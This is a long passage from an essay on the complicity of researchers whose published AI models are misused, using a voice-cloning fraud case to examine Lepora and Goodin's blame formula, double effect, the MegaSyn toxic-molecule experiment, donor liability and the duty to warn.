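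For the ordinary researcher, however, the comparison with a machine is incomplete, because people, unlike machines, have a duty to behave well, and everyone relies on them to do so. A shopkeeper who sells kitchen knives is entitled to assume that the next customer will cook with them. A researcher can likewise assume that any one person who downloads her work will use it properly, but not that everyone will. The misuser's free choice therefore gives her a partial excuse at most.

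### Taking part in a shared project

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz tried to explain complicity without relying on causation. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and hardly any of them made a noticeable difference to the destruction. Kutz held that each was accountable for what they did together because each intended to play a part in it. On his account, a person who joins a wrongful project cannot excuse herself by showing that it would have succeeded without her.

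The view that complicity requires a shared project fits a gang of fraudsters in which one member clones the voices and another makes the calls, but not a researcher who publishes her model and never meets the thief who uses it. Even a researcher who wants thefts to happen is not clearly part of a joint project. Bazargan-Forward imagines a similar case, in which a woman watching a bank robbery has a grudge against the bank and delays a passing police car by pretending to need help. The robbers get away without ever knowing she exists. She has helped them on purpose but has not acted together with them. If complicity required a shared project, she would not be complicit, which seems wrong.

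Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, widens Kutz's principle to cover people who knowingly participate even if they contribute nothing, but still requires participation. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin object that people can contribute to a project without participating in it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without becoming a Scout. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, therefore treat contribution rather than participation as the minimum for complicity. This seems the better starting point for published research, though Kutz's idea is useful for judging the researcher's co-authors, who share a project with her.

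### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians classified ways of helping in wrongdoing long before any of these philosophers. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a servant commits no mortal sin if, for fear of losing his place, he holds the ladder while his master climbs through a window to rape a young woman. In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori gave the theologians' main distinction, between formal and material cooperation, its usual form. A person cooperates formally by sharing the wrongdoer's bad will, which is always wrong. Contributing to the bad act without sharing that will is material cooperation, which is sometimes permissible.

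Material cooperation is immediate if the helper takes part in the wrongful act itself, and most theologians treat that as nearly as bad as formal cooperation. Otherwise it is mediate, and either proximate or remote depending on how closely the help is connected to the wrong. The helper needs a good enough reason for giving the help, and the reason must be stronger when the wrong is worse, the help is closer to it, or the wrongdoer could not manage without the help.

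The researcher with a grudge cooperates formally. The one who sends a self-declared fraudster a link cooperates materially and proximately, so an ordinary wish to be helpful would not be enough to justify her conduct. A theologian might even argue that only sharing the fraudster's aim could explain what she did, but her practice of sending the link to everyone who asks also explains it.

The ordinary researcher is harder to classify. A mathematician whose theorem ends up in a speech model is remote from any theft, because many people have to do skilled work in between. A researcher who publishes the model's weights is only a few steps from the thief, who then needs only a recording and a telephone. She is distant from him only in that she does not know him. The theologians' scale was designed for servants and shopkeepers, who could usually see whom they were helping, and it does not rank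 these two kinds of distance. In either case, she needs a proportionate reason to publish, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it.

### Lepora and Goodin's four factors

Lepora is a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières. After she gave a medical talk in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in what he did next.

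Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity. They count someone as complicit if she voluntarily does something that contributes to another person's wrong, and if she knows, or could and should have known, both that it contributes and that what he is doing is wrong. She need not want him to succeed. A researcher who publishes a tool knowing that some users will be thieves meets this standard. A researcher who never thought about fraud probably meets it too if the risk was easy to discover. A mathematician does not meet it if nobody could expect her to find out what her theorem would be used for.

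Being complicit in this sense means only that a person has to justify what they did. Lepora and Goodin call this *pro tanto* blameworthiness, the blame that attaches to one aspect of an act before anyone weighs the reasons in the act's favour. In 1994 aid agencies fed and treated Rwandan refugees in camps run by the forces that had just carried out the genocide. They knew that these forces would divert some of the supplies and grow stronger. Lepora and Goodin think the agencies were still right to help during the cholera epidemic, but they are more critical of particular choices, such as letting militia leaders draw up the lists of who would receive food. Likewise, a researcher may be justified in releasing a voice model without being justified in everything she releases with it.

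How much blame attaches to the act depends on four factors. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an essay that applies their framework to technology research, states the formula in symbols:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- CB is the *pro tanto* blame for the act of complicity.
- BF, the badness factor, is how bad the principal's wrong is.
- RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily (V), knew that she was contributing (Kc) and knew that the act she contributed to was wrong (Kw). If any of these is missing, and she is not at fault for her ignorance, RF is zero.
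- CF, the contribution factor, depends on how central her help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, whether she could have reversed it, and whether it came before or after the wrong. It also depends on her role in planning and how far she adapted her conduct to the wrongdoer's plan.
- SP, shared purpose, is how far her aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them and how much they guide what she does.

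The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, not how guilty the person who commits it is. In one of their examples, Sam makes Jim shoot a woman by threatening to kill Jim's wife. Jim has done the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. If the man who phoned the mother were a prisoner in a scam compound whose captors would beat him for refusing, he would be much less to blame for the theft, but the researcher's score would stay the same.

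A researcher's contribution to a theft can be central even if the theft would have succeeded without it. Lepora and Goodin call a contribution potentially essential if the wrong would have depended on it in some realistic course of events, as when a second assassin waits in case the first one misses. This partly answers the excuse that the thief could have used a rival's model, since replaceable help still carries some moral weight.

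The table gives the ordinary researcher and the one with a grudge invented scores from 0 to 1. Both women acted voluntarily and knew that fraud is wrong, but neither knew of this thief, so each scores 0.5 for responsibility. The model did most of the technical work and nobody could withdraw it, but other models existed and neither woman helped plan the call, so each scores 0.3 for contribution.

| | Ordinary researcher | Researcher with a grudge |
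|---|---|---|
| Badness of the theft (BF) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Responsibility (RF) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (CF) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shared purpose (SP) | 0 | 0.8 |
| RF × BF × CF | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| RF × SP | 0 | 0.40 |
| Blame (CB) | 0.06 | 0.46 |

The researcher with a grudge gets more than seven times as much blame as the ordinary researcher for uploading the same file. If the ordinary researcher had known about the thief's plan, her responsibility would rise to 1 and her blame would double to 0.12, which is still about a quarter of what the researcher with the grudge gets.

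### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the factors gives the right result in some cases. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint makes an essential contribution to a serious crime, but he does not act voluntarily, so his responsibility is zero and so is his blame. Adding the factors would give him a high blame score because his contribution was essential and the crime was serious.

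The second half of the formula is harder to defend because it leaves out badness. Suppose the stranger uses the cloned voice to lure the mother to her death, and murder scores 1 for badness. The ordinary researcher's blame rises from 0.06 to 0.15. A researcher who wanted the murder scores 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55, compared with 0.46 for one who wanted only theft. Hoping for a murder is surely much more than a fifth worse than hoping for a theft. One could repair this by multiplying shared purpose by badness as well, which gives 0.22 for theft and 0.55 for murder.

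A deeper problem is that nobody knows how to measure these factors. People can often agree that one wrong is worse than another without agreeing on how many times worse, but multiplication depends on that ratio. Suppose two fully responsible helpers don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. The first gives a lot of help (0.9) with a minor fraud (0.2), and the second gives less help (0.4) with a more serious one (0.5). The first scores 0.18 and the second 0.20, so the second is slightly more to blame. Replacing every badness score with its square root keeps the scale between 0 and 1 and ranks all wrongs in the same order, but the first helper then scores about 0.40 and the second about 0.28, so the first is more to blame. There is no obvious reason to prefer one scale to the other.

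It is also unclear how to assess blame when a publication contributes to several wrongs. If ten thieves use the ordinary researcher's model and her scores are added together, her total is 0.6, five times the score for knowingly helping one thief. That total may fairly reflect the harm she has to answer for, but it is a strange measure of her character, since she was no more careless than if none of them had used the model. In *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, Placani and Broadhead (2021) argue that even the seemingly obvious idea that people deserve more blame for imposing greater risks faces problems.

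Lepora and Goodin also state the formula in words, saying only that blame is a function of the four factors. That version is easier to accept. It identifies the relevant factors and whether each increases or reduces blame, and it explains why a helper with no responsibility bears no blame. Hugo Slim, who reviewed *On Complicity and Compromise* in 2013, found the framework "a bit clunky" but thought it would help people think through their options. It works well as a checklist, but nobody should use it to calculate the answer in a close case.

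### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The stranger harms the mother, while a neighbour who overhears the call, suspects a fraud and says nothing allows the harm. The researcher belongs to a third category, because she enabled the harm. She supplied something the thief needed, or removed an obstacle in his way, but did not deceive anyone herself. The English decorator who went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked enabled harm in the same way.

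In *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, Mellema (2016) distinguishes enabling harm from facilitating and condoning it, and holds that an accomplice's contribution is always blameworthy. On that view, a researcher who was right to release her model is not an accomplice. She may still owe something to the people it harmed.

In their work on the duties of rich countries toward poor ones, Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland place enabling harm between doing it and allowing it. They think an enabler should be willing to give up more than a bystander to prevent or repair the harm, but less than the person who did it. This seems plausible for the researcher. If she and a neighbour could each stop the next fraud by spending an afternoon with the bank's security staff, she would have more reason to do it, both because she knows more about the model and because a choice she made for her own purposes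 helped make the fraud possible.

The argument for compensation is more controversial. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, all things considered, but he should pay for the furniture. If people can owe compensation for justified acts, the researcher might owe it for a justified release, since she and her honest users benefit while the mother suffers the harm.

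But the hiker burned the furniture himself and got all the benefit, whereas here the thief took the money and should be the first to repay it. Most of the benefit of the release went to honest users, and a researcher who gave her model away earned no money from it to repay victims with. If she was right to publish, it would be unreasonable to expect her to repay the whole $1 million that the ten fraudsters stole in the earlier calculation, even if they cannot be found. A fund paid for by the companies that profit from synthetic speech would match the costs to the benefits better. Her duty to help prevent further thefts is much easier to defend, because it is less of a burden on her and does not depend on tracing any particular loss to her model.

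### Dividing blame among many contributors

The researcher rarely acts alone. She may have a dozen co-authors, an employer who wanted the release, reviewers who approved the paper and a website operator who hosts the files. Each of them may bear more than a small part of the blame, even though so many people contributed.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes assigning an amount of blame to the group and then dividing it among the members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Suppose a theft could happen only if a researcher released her model and at least one of two websites carried it. The method considers every order in which the three could join and, in each, assigns all the blame to the one who makes the theft possible by joining. The researcher does so in four of the six orders and each website in one, so she gets two thirds of the blame and each website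 gets a sixth.

This is a sensible way to divide a bill but a poor way to divide blame. If the three had to repay the mother's $20,000, the researcher would pay about $13,333 and each website about $3,333. With nine websites instead of two, the researcher's share of the blame would rise to nine tenths and each website's would fall to a ninetieth. But the website that gave the stranger his copy did the same thing in both cases, and its conduct is not much better because eight other websites exist.

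The method wrongly assumes that there is a fixed quantity of blame to share out. A debt can be shared out because once one person has paid the mother, the others owe her nothing. But one person's guilt does not reduce another's, as Blomberg's example of Omar and Stringer shows. If ten co-authors all knew that they were releasing a model with no adequate reason for the risk, each made a fully reckless choice, and none was only a tenth as reckless as a researcher who did it alone.

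People who contribute to the same harm may still differ in how responsible they are for it. *Resultant moral luck and the scope of moral responsibility* describes two assassins who shoot at the same man. One is unknowingly firing blanks, but his shot startles a bird, which flies into a lamppost and falls on the victim's head. The other assassin's bullet would not quite have been fatal without the bird. Both assassins have the same intentions, yet the one firing blanks seems less responsible for the death. In *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, Collins and de Haan distinguish the scope of a person's blame (what she is to blame for) from its degree. They argue that shared intentions, influence over one another and common knowledge all widen the scope of each group member's blame for what the others contribute, while the degree is mostly under her own control.

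Kutz's account is most useful for co-authors, who usually intend to release a model together, persuade one another, and have read the same draft. A co-author who only cleaned recordings for it has still joined the project of releasing the model, so if the release was reckless, she cannot escape responsibility by saying that her colleagues would have managed without her. But a co-author whom the others misled about the risk is different, because she could not have known what she was joining.

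What a careless contributor is to blame for can depend on whether the others are also at fault. In *Being implicated*, a large group of people pour solvent into a lake after a reliable source has wrongly told them that it is harmless. Adam pours in a little of it too, knowing that it is toxic. The fish would have died without his share. *Being implicated* concludes that others can fittingly resent Adam's recklessness but not blame him for the dead fish. If everyone had been culpable, each could be to blame for the deaths. Similar reasoning may apply to a large open-source project in which hundreds of volunteers innocently donate code and recordings. A volunteer who contributes knowing that the project's leaders are careless about fraud has acted badly, but if her recordings made no difference, it is doubtful that she is to blame for thefts committed with the project's work.

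An employer may be more to blame than the researcher if it planned the release and she only carried it out, particularly if it threatened to dismiss her for objecting. The threat makes her act less voluntary but not involuntary, since most researchers could find another job. Junior staff often have little power to stop a release, but they have other options. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies Lepora and Goodin's account to doctors at fertility clinics that push unproven treatments. It argues that a complicit doctor owes a meaningful response, which might mean challenging the practice, reducing her own part in it, or at least openly justifying that part while raising her concerns. A junior co-author could similarly ask for the risky files to be left out, or take her name off the paper.

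Reviewers contribute less, since they do not make the model and the authors have often put it online before review. A reviewer who notices an obvious danger and says nothing has mostly allowed harm, but she has a stronger duty to speak than a casual reader because the journal asked her to look for problems. Lepora and Goodin similarly argue that any strong swimmer on a crowded beach may be to blame for not rescuing someone who is drowning, but the lifeguard is more to blame because rescuing people is her job.

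A hosting site knows less than the researcher about what a model can do, and it may carry millions of files, so it can't be expected to study each one before accepting it. Once somebody reports that thieves are using a particular model, the site knows enough to be asked to justify hosting it. It can also stop distributing new copies from the place where most people look for them, which the researcher cannot do alone. If it leaves the model up, it needs a reason of its own, such as the number of patients who depend on it. It is not enough that the researcher uploaded the file or that another site would carry it.

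## What good intentions change

On Lepora and Goodin's account, a researcher who shares the thief's aim is far more to blame than a colleague who uploads the same file without that aim. Most researchers whose work others misuse wanted something else, such as restoring patients' speech or warning the public of a danger. How much this reduces their responsibility depends on whether it shows that they did not want the harm, or only that they had a good reason for wanting it.

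### Motive and intention

A person intends whatever she is trying to bring about, whether for its own sake or as a step toward something else. Her motive is her reason for wanting to bring it about. Suppose a researcher releases a voice model because she wants thieves to empty a few accounts, so that banks will stop relying on voice checks and everyone's savings will be safer. Her motive is admirable, but she intends the thefts because her plan depends on them.

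The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, drew this distinction in *Chandler v Director of Public Prosecutions* in 1962. Anti-nuclear campaigners had planned to enter an airbase in Essex and stop its bombers from taking off. It was a crime to enter such a place for a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the state, and the campaigners argued that nuclear disarmament would make the state safer. The judges upheld their convictions, holding that the campaigners' purpose was to put the airfield out of action and that their reasons for doing so made no difference.

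When a charge requires purpose, a good motive defeats it only if the motive shows that the defendant did not want the crime to happen. In 1985 the House of Lords considered government guidance that allowed doctors to prescribe contraceptives to some girls under 16 without telling their parents. Victoria Gillick, a mother who challenged the guidance, argued among other things that such a doctor would be helping a man to have unlawful sex with the girl. The majority disagreed, because a doctor who honestly uses clinical judgement to protect a girl's health does not have the guilty mind of an accomplice. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the overloaded lorry, in which an English court convicted a supplier who did not care whether the crime happened. Perhaps the judges were willing to excuse the doctor because the doctor had a good reason to act, while the supplier was merely indifferent.

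A researcher who releases a voice model to help patients is in much the same position as the doctor. She is not an accomplice under Learned Hand's test, because she does not want anyone to use the model to steal. But a good motive does not change what a researcher knew. Even if the researcher who sent the link to a self-declared fraudster believed that science belongs to everyone, she still knew what he was planning.

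A good motive does not rule out recklessness, because the benefit must still be worth the risk. If ten existing models already served patients just as well, a researcher's devotion to patients would not justify publishing another that enabled much more fraud. A good motive does not rule out negligence either, since kind people are often careless. A prosecutor may still decline to bring a case, or a judge may pass a lighter sentence, because the researcher meant well.

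### The doctrine of double effect

Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that a man who kills an attacker may be intending only to save his own life. Later Catholic theologians developed this idea into the doctrine of double effect, which concerns acts that a person foresees will do both good and harm. In its usual modern form, such an act is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

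1. The act is good, or at least neutral, apart from its effects.
2. The person intends only the good effect, although she foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which she achieves the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine of double effect with two bomber pilots. One destroys a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill 100 civilians nearby. The other kills 100 civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. Even if both raids shorten the war by the same amount, the doctrine forbids the second and may allow the first, because only the second pilot needs the civilians to die.

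Publishing research normally meets the first condition because sharing knowledge is not wrong in itself, though publishing stolen voice recordings would be different. The second condition rules out the researcher with a grudge against the banks.

The third rules out publishing because the researcher wants a few thefts to show the banks the danger. But it allows her to publish to warn the banks, because they can act on her paper before anyone has stolen anything. These two intentions can be hard to tell apart, even for the researcher herself. It may help her to ask whether her plan would still work if no thefts happened.

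The ordinary researcher, who does not want any thefts to happen, easily meets the first three conditions. So does the researcher who sent the fraudster the link, if she only wanted to be helpful. But she fails the fourth, proportionality, because sending the link to one man does almost no good. In nearly every realistic case of publication, then, the doctrine's verdict depends on proportionality.

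### Weighing a release against its alternatives

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) list independent oversight and wider collaboration among the benefits of making AI systems open, but also point out that openness can save adversaries years of work and billions of dollars. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* emphasises that holding back open models leaves users and businesses dependent on the paid services of a handful of firms. A researcher with a small voice model probably has little effect on national security or the structure of the industry, so she mostly has to weigh the benefit to patients against the harm to victims of fraud.

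Researchers should compare an open release of the model with other ways of releasing it, as well as with not releasing it. Nobel and colleagues object to treating AI as simply open or closed, and there are usually several options in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that an open release would bring honest users benefits worth $5 million and lead to thefts of $1 million, while a hosted service would bring them $4.8 million and lead to thefts of $100,000. The open release looks proportionate when compared with no release, because it does $4 million more good than harm. But choosing it over the hosted service gains honest users only $200,000 and costs victims $900,000.

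For this reason, the philosopher Michael Walzer thought the traditional doctrine demanded too little. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he added that soldiers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, and must accept some risk to themselves to do so. A researcher who wants to rely on her good intentions should likewise accept some expense or delay. If the hosted service cost $100,000 to run, it would still be better than open release by $600,000. A university could probably afford this, but a doctoral student could not, and it would be unreasonable to expect her to ruin herself. She might still find an organisation to host the model for her, or decide not to release it.

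Sums of this kind leave out the fact that the people who lose money never agreed to take the risk. Many philosophers consider this a reason to give those losses more weight than equal benefits to users.

### Whether a bad aim makes an act wrong

The second and third conditions of double effect assume that a bad aim can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. Judith Jarvis Thomson disagreed. In *Self-Defense* (1991), she imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, which he can't learn about by examining his own mind.

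T. M. Scanlon developed this objection in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He separates whether a person may do something from how well she made the decision. Whether she may do it usually depends on the reasons for and against the act, whatever she is thinking. Her intentions matter to how well she decided, and so to our opinion of her.

Suppose a university committee approves the release of a voice model because it will help thousands of patients and add very little fraud. The committee then learns that the author hopes for the fraud. On Scanlon's view, this reflects badly on her, but the release is no less permissible, since the patients need the model as much as before. Scanlon accepts that intentions can matter indirectly, for example because they help to predict what someone will do next. The author might help users commit fraud, so the committee would be wise to have somebody else answer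 users' questions.

Defenders of double effect reply that victims can object to the role they play in another person's plan. Warren Quinn argued in 1989 that people have a strong claim against others who try to benefit from harming them. The researcher who wants a few thefts to teach the banks a lesson is using the mother's loss for her own ends. The ordinary researcher gains nothing from that loss and would be just as successful if the mother had hung up. Discrimination also seems to support Quinn's view. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of her race wrongs her, even if he could legitimately have turned her away for not paying her last landlord.

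Thomson and Scanlon are convincing about the university committee, since patients should not have to go without a useful model just because its author is malicious. Quinn better explains what is wrong with a plan that needs victims. But their disagreement matters little for the ordinary researcher. Neither side thinks a good intention can make a disproportionate release permissible, so both would ask her about the expected fraud, the benefit to patients and the alternatives.

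### A drug-discovery model turned toward poisons

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, to talk about how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company had a program called MegaSyn that proposed new molecules and normally avoided any it predicted would be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins made it search for toxic molecules instead, similar to the nerve agent VX. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

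Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the results made both scientists uncomfortable. They wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and decided not to narrow the list of molecules or test any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, points out that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not that the new molecules were poisonous.

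Urbina and Ekins published a warning in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 with Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Swiss government laboratory that runs the conference. They disclosed the idea, the speed and the general nature of the results but withheld the details of their method, though reviewers could ask to see them. The Swiss laboratory approved the text before they submitted it, and the editor and reviewers then removed more, as Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. After five months, the journal accidentally published the paper before telling its authors.

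The paper's authors had spent decades using computers to improve people's health, and some of their projects involved Ebola and neurotoxins. Yet until the invitation arrived, they had never considered that anyone might misuse their models. "We were naive in thinking about the potential misuse of our trade," they wrote. Because they had always tried to avoid toxic molecules, they did not consider how useful the same knowledge would be to someone looking for toxic ones. The researcher who never thought about fraud may be in the same position. The doctrine of double effect does not help her, since it concerns harms that a person has foreseen.

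The warning itself is defensible under the doctrine. Urbina and Ekins intended to generate toxic designs, but a list of designs on a company's computer harms nobody, and they wanted the designs only as evidence. The paper could also succeed without anyone making a weapon, because readers could take precautions as soon as they read it.

Whether publication was proportionate is less clear. In its favour, the paper drew the attention of people who could act on the danger. The team briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ekins lists invitations from several other government bodies. Other drug designers had presumably been as naive about the danger as the authors. The paper probably taught a capable attacker little, since similar software was freely available and the authors left out the working details. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific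 American that the team was right to stop once it had demonstrated the threat.

But the paper also brought the idea to the attention of people who might never have thought of it. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could speed up weapons development. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence expert at George Mason University, doubted that the experiment showed much about real weapons, because past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice. Her point makes publication look less dangerous, but it also makes the warning less valuable. She thought the access restrictions the team proposed could be premature.

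The team could have briefed governments privately, and the Swiss government's laboratory already knew. Private briefings would have avoided most of the publicity but would not have reached the companies that own such programs and need to protect them. On balance, the decision to publish without the details seems defensible. Ekins later asked whether it should have happened at all, and he now recommends weighing benefits and risks before starting such work. That is good advice, because the team had to guard the molecules once they were on the company's computer, whether or not it published.

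### Gifts and the duty of care

Many researchers give their code and models away. American tort law has no general exemption for generosity, and Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, thinks that donated code should not get one either. Choi still takes seriously the feeling that it is ungrateful to sue someone over a gift, since volunteers could have contributed nothing and people who pay nothing can hardly demand quality.

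Charities were once exempt from liability. Massachusetts adopted charitable immunity in 1876, and about forty states eventually had it. From the 1940s onward most of them abolished it, partly because liability insurance had become easier to buy and partly because judges concluded that a charity's good work does not excuse harm to a particular person. Choi (2026) argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that people who expect open-source AI models to be immune are relying on this discredited theory. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) similarly wants openness to stay within ordinary ethical and legal limits.

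Choi's main comparison is with food donation. Under the common law, someone who gave away tainted food owed the same care as someone who sold it. As charitable immunity disappeared, legislators worried that fear of lawsuits would stop people from donating, and every state passed a law to protect donors. Congress followed with the Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996, which protects anyone who donates apparently wholesome food in good faith, except in cases of gross negligence (especially serious carelessness) or intentional misconduct. Nearly every state also protected blood banks from strict liability for infected blood but still let patients sue for negligence. Legislators did not grant complete immunity in either case, even though the donations fed people or saved lives.

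Critics of liability answer that it would discourage people from giving their work to the public. Choi cites an estimate that widely used open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion to the firms that use it. Most projects have a single maintainer, who is often unpaid and would lose very little by stopping. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, even AI companies might be unable to get insurance, in which case only the richest could bear the risk themselves.

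The history of food donation partly supports this worry, since fear of being sued can evidently deter people even when nobody sues. Walmart's reluctance to donate for fear of liability helped persuade Congress to pass the Act, but a study ten years later found no documented lawsuit against a food donor, before or after the Act.

Choi replies that software has too many careless contributions, so discouraging some would be an improvement. That may be true of code, but it is less obviously true of voice models for people with rare speech disorders, which few companies would bother to build.

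Existing safe harbours leave gaps. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects volunteers at nonprofit organisations from claims of ordinary negligence, but it does not protect the organisations or a researcher who uploads a model on her own. The European Union's new product liability directive exempts developers of free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity from its no-fault liability, but victims may still be able to sue them for negligence under national law.

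Choi would add a safe harbour for academic work, preferably on research-only websites, and would hold other donors to either a professional standard or a gross negligence standard. The voice-cloning paper would qualify for the safe harbour. The weights probably would not if the researcher let anyone download and run them, since Choi excludes code that people can readily use outside a research setting. The researcher would have a much better claim if a site gave the weights only to qualified researchers.

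Choi's analogy is limited here because tainted food is defective and harms the person who eats it. Choi is mostly concerned with the software equivalent, code with security holes. A voice model that a thief uses to rob someone else has no such defect. Choi therefore shows that a researcher cannot escape a duty of care by charging nothing. Whether that duty covers misuse by strangers is a separate question, and the answer should be the same whether she sells the model or gives it away.

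### Equal care and unequal luck

Suppose two researchers release similar voice models in the same week, with the same safeguards and after weighing the risks equally carefully. Thieves use one model to rob a hundred families and ignore the other. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed such cases in the 1970s as cases of moral luck. In one of Nagel's examples, a driver who neglected to have his brakes checked kills a child who runs into the road. People blame him far more than they blame an equally negligent driver who encounters no child, although most believe that people deserve blame only for what they can control.

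The two researchers made the same choice on the same evidence, so releasing the models was either reasonable for both or reckless for both. The thefts do not change which it was, and if it was reckless, the researcher whose model nobody misused was just lucky.

The two researchers differ in what they have to answer for. One contributed to a hundred thefts, and the families can reasonably ask her to explain herself. Williams thought that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a special kind of regret that a bystander would not, and that we would think less of him if he shrugged the accident off. Similarly, the unlucky researcher has more reason than her colleague to contact the banks and the victims, even if she did nothing wrong.

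The law can treat equally careless researchers very differently, because a negligence suit requires a loss. If 100 equally careless researchers each have a 1% chance of causing a $1 million loss, on average one will have to pay $1 million and the other 99 will pay nothing. Charging each researcher $10,000 would raise the same amount and match their equal fault much better, but courts have no way of finding careless people who have harmed nobody. Insurance can spread the cost in a similar way if all 100 buy it.

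Bad luck can also distort people's judgement of the original decision. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A jury that has heard from a hundred defrauded families may struggle to believe that a careful researcher could have expected much less fraud. If a poisoner had learned something from Urbina and Ekins's paper, many people would now call the paper reckless, although its authors would have known no more when they submitted it.

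Still, because the two models are so similar, the thefts are some evidence that both were riskier than either researcher had thought. Once the lucky researcher hears of the thefts, she has almost as much reason as her colleague to reconsider her next release.

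## What public warnings and other precautions change

A researcher who reconsiders her next release will probably think first of a warning, because writing one takes almost no effort. How much good it does depends on who reads it and what they can do about the danger.

The warning in the voice-cloning paper may help an honest but careless user, who might otherwise post a clone of his father's voice that anyone could use to ask relatives for money. It may also help a bank that still accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity, if someone there reads machine-learning papers. The warning gives the stranger no reason to stop, since he already knows that fraud is a crime. The mother could have protected herself by hanging up and calling her son, but she would not have read the paper. People like her hear about cloned voices from banks, newspapers and the police.

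Even a bank can do little with a general warning that people might misuse a voice-cloning model. Its security staff could do much more with sample clones, figures on how often the clones pass common voice checks, and a few months to prepare before anyone can download the weights.

### The duty to warn

American product law requires sellers to warn buyers about foreseeable dangers that are not obvious, on the assumption that a buyer who knows of a danger will try to avoid it. A victim can rarely prove what she would have done if she had seen a better warning, so courts, as Ramakrishnan explains, have adopted a "heeding presumption", which lets her reach a jury on fairly weak evidence that she would have followed the warning.

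It makes sense to presume that the buyer of a harsh hair product would have heeded a warning, but it would be absurd to presume the same of a thief. The mother would have a stronger complaint that the researcher did not warn the banks. Courts sometimes accept a warning to someone other than the person at risk. For example, a drug company can usually meet its duty by warning doctors. The comparison is imperfect because doctors decide who gets the drug, while banks have no say in who gets the model.

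A seller who warns about a product's dangers must still make it safer where that is reasonable. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, the court described the maker's duty as a continuum. Some dangers require only a warning, others require a stronger warning, and a company that learns nobody should take its drug must stop selling it. The court was applying negligence law, so its reasoning could extend to a researcher who gives her model away. If it does, she would also have to consider the more demanding precautions, because a warning does little to stop fraudsters.

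### *Herceg v. Hustler*

Even a clear warning to the right person can fail. In August 1981 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed an article about autoerotic asphyxia, a sexual practice in which people restrict their own oxygen. An editor's note told readers not to attempt it, and the two-page article warned at least ten times that the practice was dangerous or deadly. Troy D., who was fourteen, died after reading the article and imitating the practice. His mother, Diane Herceg, and the friend who had found his body sued the magazine.

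The trial judge dismissed the plaintiffs' negligence and product liability claims and let them argue only that the article had incited Troy. A jury awarded them $182,000 in total. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the award because the article could not fairly be read as advocating the practice, let alone inciting it.

The warnings helped *Hustler* by making it hard to argue that the magazine had urged anyone to try what it described. But the decision does not establish that a warning satisfies the duty of care. No jury considered whether the magazine had been careless, and the appeals court refused to guess what one would have found. Judge Jones agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their other claims. The majority was hostile to claims based on carelessness anyway, because it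 thought they could just as easily make a publisher liable for an article about hang-gliding.

The court contrasted the article with a contest in which a California radio station offered money to the first listener to reach a certain place. Two teenagers raced there and caused an accident that killed someone. The station had joked on air that people should get their children off the street, but had not asked its listeners to drive carefully. The Supreme Court of California upheld the station's liability for negligence. The victim had not been listening and so, like the mother, could not have acted on a warning from the station. The joke also suggests that the station knew that its contest might endanger people.

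Courts pay little attention to a disclaimer when its author's conduct contradicts it. The disclaimers in *Hit Man* did not protect Paladin, and Christopher Arthur's did not protect him once he had given his lesson. If the researcher condemns fraud in her paper but advertises on her website that the model can fool anyone's relatives, a jury will probably give more weight to the advertisement.

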